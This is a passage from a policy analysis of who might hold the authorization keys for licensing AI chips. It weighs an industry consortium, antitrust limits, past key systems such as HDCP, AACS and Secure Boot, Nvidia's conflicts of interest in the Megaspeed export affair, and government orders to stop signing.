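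The provider itself was the problem in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Senate's questions to Huang. According to TechSpot, firms such as Megaspeed built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed could have refused those customers at any time, but its business was serving them. The new rule therefore covers indirect as well as direct access, although investigators still have to find out who is behind each customer.

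Google rents its TPUs to outside customers and also uses them to train its own Gemini models. When Anthropic rents TPUs, Google can count the chips, estimate the computation and report both. It could also refuse a rival for commercial reasons. When Google trains Gemini, no outside provider could cut it off. Under the record-keeping that Heim and colleagues proposed, Google would then be reporting on itself, though a regulator could audit its reports against power use and chip deliveries.

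## Could an industry consortium hold the keys?

An industry consortium could hold authorization keys, but it would probably need a law behind it, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to decide together who may use AI chips. Industry bodies have handled keys for billions of televisions, disc players and PCs. Some shared control among companies with different interests, but in other cases one company ended up with the keys, as Microsoft did with the software that starts most PCs.

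### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main consortium of leading AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its executive director named the same six members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Nobody has formally proposed the Forum as a key holder, but it is the obvious body to examine because its members build the most advanced models and own much of the world's AI computing power.

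The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, according to its *Our mission*. Members' fees fund it, and unlike the Semiconductor Industry Association, it does not lobby. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, republished by the data site Siviq. Most of the six current directors work on policy or public affairs at their companies.

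The Frontier Model Forum is tiny. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for FY 2024 and $3 million for FY 2025. In the year to June 2024, the Forum spent about $1 million, including roughly $202,000 on lawyers and less than $25,000 on information technology.

It uses this money mostly to produce advice. Its working groups have published briefs and technical reports on testing models for dangerous abilities, on safeguards and on outside assessments. It also manages a $12 million fund for safety research. It recently released a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to the one security teams use to rate software flaws.

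Members also share sensitive information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and in a May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking for clearer legal protections. An arrangement for the six companies to vote on a competitor's computing power would need much more care than this agreement to share information.

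Nvidia, AMD and Huawei do not belong to the Forum. Its members include two chipmakers, Google and Amazon, as well as Microsoft and Meta, which design AI chips mainly for their own data centers. But all four are members as AI developers. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and the Forum has no category for companies that mainly sell chips.

So a Forum key would do nothing on most AI chips unless Nvidia agreed to put the matching public key in its products.

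### What the Forum would have to become

To sign operating licenses, the Forum would need a register of chips, identity records from every participating chipmaker, secure signing equipment at several sites and people on call at all hours. Keeping two people on duty around the clock at each of two sites takes about 20 employees. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, more than the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025. The Forum's members could easily pay this, so money isn't the real obstacle.

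The board is a bigger problem because its members may want to hold back their rivals. If each of the six members held a key and any four could issue a license, every data center in the scheme, including those of Chinese developers and American start-ups, would need the consent of four large American companies. The Forum could add outside directors, chipmakers and foreign members, but enough of these changes would in effect make it a new organization.

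Some of its members are already planning a new organization, though for a different purpose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a self-regulatory body by early 2027, according to a report relayed in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. OpenAI had confirmed on September 15 that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The reported plan does not include licensing chips, and its backers have not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

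Their model is FINRA, the private organization that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a law requiring membership, a developer that dislikes the new body's decisions can leave.

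A consortium that held an authorization key would not have this weakness, because a developer that left would still need licenses for its chips. That would give a private body more power over companies than FINRA has, possibly with no government agency overseeing it.

American courts might object to a consortium holding the keys. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private body that regulates brokerages, from expelling Alpine Securities until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court thought the Constitution probably does not let a private body exercise that kind of government power unsupervised. Letting an AI company's licenses lapse could put it out of business within a week. If Congress gave a consortium this power, it would probably have to provide for a government review before the licenses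 ran out. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on the question by the law professor Kevin Frazier.

### Competition law and joint refusals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A consortium with an authorization key could face legal trouble for refusing licenses to one company, which would look like a boycott by that company's competitors, or to everyone, which would look like an agreement to cut output.

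In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) has few concerns about genuine standard-setting. Roughly 600 private organizations set standards in the United States, and courts usually defer to their experts. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, a court upheld a standards body's decision to reject a manufacturer's design. The court held that the manufacturer had to show either that the body had discriminated against it or that the whole arrangement was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

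A consortium could probably defend a rule that every data center must pass the same security inspection before it gets a license. It would have more difficulty defending a rule that gave members' data centers licenses automatically and required everyone else to apply.

Two of Hovenkamp's other cases concern the misuse of standards bodies. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organized votes inside the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, regardless of the product's merits. In *Hydrolevel*, people from one company used a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's valve. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. A licensing consortium could likewise be liable if one member's employee misused its procedures to delay a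 rival's licenses.

A soft pause would be much harder to defend. Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement among competitors to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, partly because courts have generally not supported such agreements and partly because the companies would choose the pace that maximized their profits. He says a sufficiently powerful threat might change the courts' attitude. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that agreed to switch off rivals' chips to protect humanity would be making a similar argument.

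A court may soon consider part of this question. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow their development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, such as an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to the companies agreeing to do so. The defendants may well deny that they agreed on anything, but members of a consortium could hardly deny it if they jointly withheld signatures.

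Congress could exempt such a body from antitrust law, but the idea has little support in Washington. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. By the fall, the companies were asking for a broad one, and the administration was dismissing the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticize the request, calling it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

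Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Many of them would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs, who can still sue for three times their losses. Those losses could be enormous if a consortium stopped thousands of data centers.

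All this pushes a consortium toward carrying out licensing decisions rather than making them. If a government decides who may have a license and orders the consortium to sign accordingly, the members have much less to agree on and a court has far fewer grounds to object.

### HDCP and its master key

The entertainment and electronics industries have more experience managing keys jointly than AI companies do. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video as it travels from a player to a screen, usually over an HDMI cable. Intel designed it, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection licenses it to manufacturers and issues the keys.

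In the first version, every device had 40 secret numbers and a public 40-bit ID in which exactly 20 bits were 1s. The licensing company kept a master key, a secret table of 40 rows and 40 columns. To make a device's secret numbers, the company picked the 20 columns that matched the 1s in the device's ID and added them together, row by row.

When someone connected a player to a television, the two devices exchanged IDs. The player then added up 20 of its own secret numbers, selected by the television's ID, and the television did the same with the player's ID. The master table was symmetric, so both got the same total and could use it to set up encryption without revealing their secret numbers to each other.

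The licensing company could revoke a device by putting its ID on a signed list, which studios distributed on new discs. A player that had read the list would not send protected video to that device. Revocation worked only while nobody else could make new IDs with matching secrets.

Researchers warned in 2001 that HDCP's arithmetic used only addition, so someone who extracted the secrets of about 40 suitable devices could work out the entire master key. In September 2010 an anonymous person published the key online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then compute working secrets for any ID, and if the licensing company revoked one, the attacker could make another. Replacing the master key would have cut off the televisions and players people already owned, so Intel instead threatened to sue anyone who used the leaked key in a product. A later version of HDCP, which uses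 public-key certificates, protects 4K video, but most people had to buy new equipment to get it.

Studios and electronics makers agreed to HDCP's rules, but one company's subsidiary held the master key, so control was never spread among them. When that key leaked, the scheme failed for every manufacturer at once. Petrie's off-switch mostly avoids relying on a single master secret, since its main security blocks contain only public keys. The backup blocks that share a secret with the authorizer would need more care, because if all their secrets were derived from one master number, a thief would again need to steal only that number.

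### AACS, a key system with eight founders

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects films on Blu-ray discs and on its defunct rival, HD DVD. Eight companies founded its licensing body: Disney, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba and Warner Bros. This divided power between companies with different interests. Film studios wanted strict protection, while companies that sold players didn't want their customers' machines to stop working.

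The licensing body gave each licensed player a set of secret device keys. Every disc carried a block of encrypted data that a player could unlock with its device keys to obtain the key to the film in several steps. If someone extracted the keys from one player, the body could change the block on future discs so that every player except the compromised one could still unlock it.

Hackers soon found that the weakest players were programs on ordinary PCs, whose memory they could search for keys. In February 2007 one hacker published a processing key, a number produced partway through the unlocking steps. The licensing body had not yet revoked any players, so every player derived the same processing key from every disc released so far, and that key could help unlock them all. The body's lawyers sent letters demanding that websites remove it. On May 1, users of the news site Digg reposted the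 key so many times that the site gave up deleting it.

The licensing body's technical response worked as designed. The body revoked the compromised software's keys, so users had to install an update to play new films, and discs with a new block reached shops in late May. But hackers had reportedly extracted the next processing key from a preview disc a week earlier. Nothing could protect the discs already sold, since they could not be changed.

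Unlike HDCP's first version, AACS was therefore able to recover from its leak, though each recovery was brief. AACS also shows that companies with different interests can run a revocation system together. But they had settled the rules beforehand in their license agreements, and users of a revoked program only had to install a free update. Eight companies might find it harder to agree on revoking a data center worth billions of dollars, particularly if it belonged to one of them.

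The founders also didn't share control with the many other companies that made players and signed the license agreement. An authorization consortium could likewise divide power among its members but give most owners of AI chips no say.

### How Microsoft came to sign for most PCs

The UEFI Forum, a consortium of PC, chip and software companies, writes the standard for PC firmware. In 2011 it added Secure Boot, which lets a PC check the signature on an operating system's first program before running it. Each PC stores a list of certificates identifying the signers it trusts, and the manufacturer controls changes to that list with its platform key, the key involved in the PKfail case. The standard doesn't specify whose certificates belong on the list, and the UEFI Forum did not set up its own signing service.

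Microsoft filled the gap by requiring manufacturers that wanted its certification for Windows 8 PCs to ship them with Secure Boot turned on and the certificate for Windows installed. Hardly any PC manufacturer could do without Windows. Manufacturers generally also installed a second Microsoft certificate, which the company uses to vouch for other firms' start-up software. That software includes the small programs on add-in cards, so even a graphics card maker like Nvidia needs Microsoft's signature for its cards to work normally when such a PC starts.

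The arrangement left Linux, the main free alternative to Windows, without a signature that new PCs would accept. Matthew Garrett, who then worked at the Linux company Red Hat, explained in 2012 why its Fedora version would use a signature from Microsoft. Red Hat could have asked manufacturers to install a Fedora key, but it couldn't have reached all of them, and smaller Linux projects would have had less influence with manufacturers. A common key for all of Linux needed an organization to guard it and check applicants, which Garrett expected to cost millions of dollars, while Microsoft's service cost $99.

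Linux developers then wrote a small program called shim so that they would need Microsoft's signature less often. Microsoft signs shim, which contains the Linux distribution's own public key. The PC checks Microsoft's signature on shim, and shim checks the distribution's signature on everything that loads after it. A distribution can release new versions of Linux without asking Microsoft to sign each one, but it still needs a new signature from Microsoft whenever shim changes.

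Owners were also protected because Microsoft required manufacturers of ordinary Windows 8 PCs to let them turn Secure Boot off or add their own keys. Microsoft forbade this on tablets with Arm processors, and with Windows 10 it let PC manufacturers decide whether to offer the off switch. An authorization scheme for AI chips could not offer an off switch, because the owners it is meant to restrain would use it.

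Microsoft has mostly signed its competitors' software with little trouble, but it can also block that software by mistake. In August 2024, a Windows security update blocked old versions of the Linux boot loader shim that had known flaws. The update was supposed to skip PCs with both Windows and Linux installed, but it failed to recognize some of them, and Linux would no longer start. Their owners could get around the problem by turning off Secure Boot, but the owner of an AI chip whose license failed to arrive would have to wait for the authorizer.

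### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates lasted 15 years. Two expired in June 2026, and the one for Windows expired in October. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023 and delivered them in stages through Windows Update, while manufacturers built them into most new PCs.

Microsoft could not replace all the certificates alone. One of the new certificates authorizes later changes to a PC's list of trusted signers. A PC accepts it only if it is signed with the manufacturer's platform key, so manufacturers had to sign it for their existing models. Some older PCs also needed a firmware update first. On PCs that no longer receive Windows updates, the owner or other software had to install the new certificates.

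The expiry dates could pass without a mass failure because PC firmware generally ignores them when it checks a start-up program. A PC that missed the change still starts with its old software. But it can't receive some later security fixes for the start-up process, and it may reject a new version of shim that carries only the new signature.

An operating license can't be this forgiving, because the chip has to stop when its license expires. If a licensing consortium changed its keys and some data centers missed the update, their chips would shut down. To prevent this, the consortium would have to keep both the old and new keys valid for months, and during that time a thief with the old key could keep issuing licenses.

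The UEFI Forum shared control of the standard among its members but left signing to whoever would do it. Microsoft already had the product that every manufacturer needed and was willing to run the service cheaply, so control of signing passed to Microsoft without a vote. The same could easily happen with AI chips if a consortium agreed on a common license format but didn't pay for a signing service. Nvidia would be the natural company to provide one, since it sells most of the chips and already checks their identities.

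### Caliptra, a shared design without a shared key

Caliptra is a design for a root of trust that any company can build into its data center chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs. The companies have published the design and its code, so auditors can study this part of a chip without asking a chipmaker for its trade secrets. Auditors would still have to check that the finished chip matched the published design.

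The group behind Caliptra does not hold a key to everyone's chips. Each chipmaker puts the fingerprint of its own firmware signing key into its products, so AMD cannot sign firmware for an Nvidia chip. Caliptra can also require a second signature on its firmware from the chip's owner. A cloud provider that uses this option can reject firmware it has not approved, even if the chipmaker has signed it.

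A consortium could help by adapting Caliptra's second firmware signature, which was meant for owners. Its members could agree on a similar slot for a treaty body, and use the chip's read-only memory to require signatures from both the chipmaker and the treaty body. A chipmaker could then no longer remove a license check from firmware on its own, and the consortium would not need to hold any key.

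## What conflicts of interest would companies bring to the role?

A chipmaker that held an authorization key would usually lose money by refusing a license, so it would be tempted to approve customers it ought to turn away. AI developers would instead be tempted to refuse licenses to their competitors, because they could gain from doing so. The most detailed recent evidence about chipmakers concerns Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States. Nvidia has since strengthened its compliance program, but the people who run it still work for a company that makes its money by selling chips.

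### What a refusal costs the seller

Nvidia took in about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, mostly from data center products. If it refuses an order when chips are scarce, it loses almost nothing, because it can sell the chips to another customer. Refusing is expensive when supply is plentiful or when the chips suit only one market.

The H20 was one such chip, designed by Nvidia for China with performance low enough to satisfy the US export rules of the time. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for it, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, largely for stock it couldn't sell elsewhere. Huang compared the write-off to the size of many whole semiconductor companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025).

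A chipmaker that refused to renew an operating license would lose no money immediately, because the customer would already have paid for the chips. The loss would come later, since a customer whose chips had stopped would be unlikely to order more, and other customers would hear about it.

A soft pause would cost a chipmaker far more than losing one customer would. Few companies would buy new chips that had to stand idle, so a pause of one or two years could eliminate most of the chipmaker's sales. Its shareholders would want the pause to end early, and if the license check were in firmware, the chipmaker could end the pause without anyone else's approval.

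### When does the penalty outweigh the profit?

Suppose a chipmaker receives a $10 billion order from a customer that it believes will send the chips to China illegally. At a 70% margin, which is close to Nvidia's, the order yields a profit of $7 billion. For an order this large, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, or $20 billion.

If *p* is the chance that the government imposes the full penalty, the seller's expected penalty is *p* × $20 billion. This exceeds the $7 billion profit only if *p* is above 35%. The threshold is half the profit margin, whatever the size of the order. If the government also confiscated the profit, the threshold would fall to 7/27, or about 26%.

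Regulators often settle for less than the maximum penalty. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, roughly 14% of the maximum, for selling about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. But in February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum, about $252 million, over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The table applies different penalties to the hypothetical order.

| Penalty as a share of the cap | Penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to cancel the profit |
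|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion | 35% |
| 50% | $10 billion | 70% |
| 35% | $7 billion | 100% |
| 14% | $2.8 billion | No chance is high enough |

The calculation leaves out criminal liability. A person who willfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Shareholders can't bear that penalty for them, so it probably worries executives more than any fine on the company. But prosecutors have to prove willfulness, which gives executives a reason not to ask too many questions about a good customer.

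Commerce can also take away a company's right to export, which for a chipmaker with worldwide sales would be much worse than a fine. But the government might not dare to do this. In April 2018 Commerce cut the Chinese telecom company ZTE off from American suppliers, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and Commerce lifted the ban in July in return for a large fine and new management. A ban on Nvidia's exports would halt data center projects in allied countries and damage an American company that the administration wants to succeed.

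The seller also risks its reputation. A 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $10 billion for every trillion dollars of market value, which is more than the profit on the whole order. In a shortage, the seller could sell the chips to someone else, so refusing a suspicious customer would lose it only the extra that customer would pay. If that extra were 10% of the price, or $1 billion, a 5% chance of the full penalty would be enough to deter the sale. The 35% threshold therefore applies only if the civil penalty is the sole deterrent and no one else wants the chips.

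### Stakes in some customers and not others

Nvidia also invests in the companies that buy its chips. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025 and $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. It has also invested in xAI, now part of SpaceX, and in the AI cloud providers CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale. These holdings change with each funding round and share sale.

Nvidia can have close financial ties to its customers, as it does with CoreWeave. In January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. Under an earlier agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, it promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold cloud capacity through April 2032. If CoreWeave and a neocloud without Nvidia's money both failed a security inspection, Nvidia could lose future orders from either company by letting its licenses lapse, but with CoreWeave it would also risk reducing the value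 of its stake.

A keyholder would be most tempted to favor some companies over others if licenses were scarce. If an agreement allowed only a tenth of the world's AI chips to run, whoever chose that tenth would decide which AI companies survived. If Nvidia held the keys, it would be choosing between companies it partly owns and their competitors. Buterin's device-independent signatures would remove this conflict, because a signer could not authorize one company's chips without authorizing everyone's.

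Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it less reason to help one against the other. A start-up that Nvidia hasn't invested in would not have this protection against Nvidia favoring its competitors.

### Charging for permission

A company that signs licenses could also charge for them. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. If it is rented all year, it earns about $17,500 and uses around $1,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ignoring staff and buildings, an owner who had already paid for the chip would do better to pay up to $16,500 a year for a license than to leave the chip idle. Large cloud providers would anticipate this and insist on a fixed fee before buying, but small neoclouds have less bargaining power.

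Nvidia already charges different customers different prices for similar technology. The license for its GeForce gaming driver has forbidden most data center use since late 2017, which steers businesses toward its more expensive chips. Violations are hard to police, but an authorization key would let Nvidia enforce the license.

Nvidia could also stop licensing old chips so that customers had to replace them, or refuse licenses to second-hand chips and to machines that use a competitor's networking equipment. It could defend any of these decisions on security grounds, and sometimes it would be right. For example, smugglers may know how to defeat an old chip's license check. A regulator without access to the design would have trouble telling whether a claimed weakness was real.

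A law could ban license fees or have a public body set them. Checking a chipmaker's technical excuses would require engineers who don't work for the company.

### Competitors as judges

An AI developer in a licensing consortium would have a different conflict of interest, because it would benefit when competitors couldn't run their chips. Even without refusing a license, it could delay a competitor's model until after the release of its own by asking for another month of paperwork. License applications would also reveal how many chips a competitor had and when it was adding more.

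Committees usually handle conflicts of interest by having the interested member abstain, but this works badly here. If OpenAI applied for licenses and abstained, its competitors would decide. If they abstained too, hardly anyone would be left to vote.

Investments among the companies would complicate the voting. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum each held a key and four had to sign, those three could block any license. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the alliances would be unstable and hard for outsiders to follow. Start-ups would be most at risk, because all six members might want to keep out a new competitor.

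### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), a summary of press reports. The records do not show that the hardware reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's links to past Chinese state investment.

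According to a timeline the Department of Justice (2026) published with the Commerce Department, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in the criminal investigation.

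Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). He told the Senate that he had not believed she was a spy or an intelligence asset. *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he denied ever giving her confidential or sensitive information.

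On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that its CEO, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The board's chair later said the board did "not intend" to bring him back, but it reinstated him within days (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said on November 23 that input from senior levels of the US government had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. The shares rose 31.5% in a day, according to CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Directors have a duty to shareholders, who plainly wanted him back. A board that also oversaw an authorization key would face the same pressure whenever refusing an authorization threatened the share price.

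Huang gave sworn testimony to two House committees on December 1. According to the Republican majority's account, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. He said that his general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance. Huang, who had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, now said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, went further, saying in a statement to reporters that Huang agreed some Nvidia chips had reached China. Neither account includes an admission by Huang that Megaspeed's chips had reached China.

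Teter's interview the next day bears more directly on who should hold a key. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation of her. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to enforcement officials. Teter asked them about their investigation of Megaspeed, and they replied that sharing information about an ongoing case would be highly unusual. When the committee asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility."

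That answer is ambiguous, and the man who gave it also believed his boss had withheld information from him. A company may also have an innocent reason to ask whether its customer is in trouble. But if Nvidia had been signing Megaspeed's licenses, the executives at that meeting could have decided whether Megaspeed's data centers kept running, and the enforcement officials who declined to talk to Teter might have had no say.

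Nvidia's sales block may also have been incomplete. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Teter said he ordered the block in October 2025, four months after the date the Justice Department and Nvidia give. The accounts may refer to separate steps, but no public explanation reconciles them. Teter also indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block.

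Operating licenses would have closed this gap, since a chip bought through a server maker would still have needed a signature. But they would have worked only if Nvidia had wanted to withhold the signature. Teter said that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

Nvidia argues that it did more than the law required. A spokesperson quoted by Gioino said Nvidia blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, although the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a license. Meeks has asked why the administration didn't warn Nvidia. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, has asked Commerce for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. If officials suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and never told Nvidia to stop selling to it, the affair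 is also evidence that a government might be slow to use an authorization key.

On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that he wanted to find out the truth about the recent reports. He also admitted that until recently he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics well enough.

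Investigators have not yet established whether Megaspeed diverted chips or, if it did, who helped. The FBI is separately examining whether Alice Huang broke laws on foreign agents, according to Kagi News. Nvidia received a subpoena but is not the focus of the export case. Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang. Nvidia's independent directors are still investigating on their own.

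### Lobbying over sales to China

Nvidia has also tried to change the export rules that it would have to apply as a license issuer. The National (2025) reported that in December 2025 Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee and urged them to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting. He told reporters that he didn't consider Huang "to be an objective, credible source," according to Fortune (2025).

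MeriTalk reported that President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the profits. That arrangement gives the government, too, a financial interest in approving sales.

Part of the case for selling chips to China is that it is catching up anyway. Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then soon revised this to say it was "nanoseconds behind." Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China's own leaders and AI developers were far less confident. Huang may well believe what he said, but a license issuer with his interests would have to keep judging how close China is, and each judgment would affect its revenue.

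Nvidia also helped draft the conditions for these sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler sent Teter the proposed national security conditions for H200 exports in early 2026. To assist Kessler, Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call between US government agencies. Nvidia was therefore speaking for its customers in a discussion of how far to restrict them, though officials often ask an industry whether a rule is workable, and Kessler could have ignored the edits.

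Huang has not changed his mind about the policy. An index to his December 1 interview, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), lists his answer that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. In his Senate statement, he argued more generally that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

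### Nvidia's reforms and the case for trusting a global seller

On November 17, while Huang was out of office, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as the other members. They meet at least quarterly and can hire outside experts. Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams were to report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business. This gives an employee a way around the sales department if they think a big customer is smuggling.

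Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer. On November 23 it said the officer would report to the board's governance committee, but a week later it said the officer would report to the chief executive and the board. The change may mean little, but in the Megaspeed case the compliance officer might have had to investigate the chief executive. Huang will also be the boss of Nvidia's new vice president for global intelligence and of its chief security officer, who now reports directly to him.

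These reforms make it harder for one executive to protect a customer quietly. They don't change how Nvidia earns its money, and Nvidia can reverse them. At the December 3 hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Nvidia held an authorization key, overseers would have much more to watch, because the company would be making decisions every week about data centers already in operation.

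The best commercial argument for trusting Nvidia is that it sells worldwide, and customers would not buy chips that it might switch off unfairly. If it cut off a Brazilian data center to please the center's American competitor, buyers elsewhere would more seriously consider Google's or Huawei's chips. A government has no such sales to lose, so a global seller might be more careful about refusing honest customers.

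But customers punish wrongful refusals much more than wrongful approvals. A neocloud in Malaysia would be alarmed if Nvidia shut down an honest neighbor, but might not even know that Nvidia had licensed a smuggler. The wish to look fair would protect honest customers without doing much to stop dishonest ones. Nvidia has also stopped promising to treat everyone alike. Its November 30 announcement commits it to "America First-and-Best Supply," which gives customers in the United States and allied countries the first and best access to its leading chips.

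## Can a home government force a company to use its keys?

The government of the country where a company is based can stop the company from signing for a customer much more easily than it can force the company to sign. Sanctions and export laws already let governments ban dealings with particular customers. If chips needed regular operating licenses, such a ban would shut down the customer's chips. The US government has also tried to make companies sign things against their will, but its best-known attempt ended before an appeals court could rule. A Chinese company would be much less likely to succeed in refusing either kind of order.

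### Orders to stop signing

BIS can stop a company's sales with a single "is informed" letter, which takes effect without a public notice or a hearing. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that covered its A100 and H100 chips bound for China and Russia.

US export rules also forbid companies from servicing a product they know was exported illegally. Today this might stop Nvidia from repairing a smuggled GPU, but the GPU would keep working anyway. If the GPU needed a new license every six days, as in Petrie's firmware example, Nvidia would probably break the rule by renewing the license.

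Sanctions can apply to customers who have not misused their chips. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and ban Americans from dealing with people and organizations the government names. No court has to approve the names first. Anyone who willfully breaks the ban risks prison, as with the export rules.

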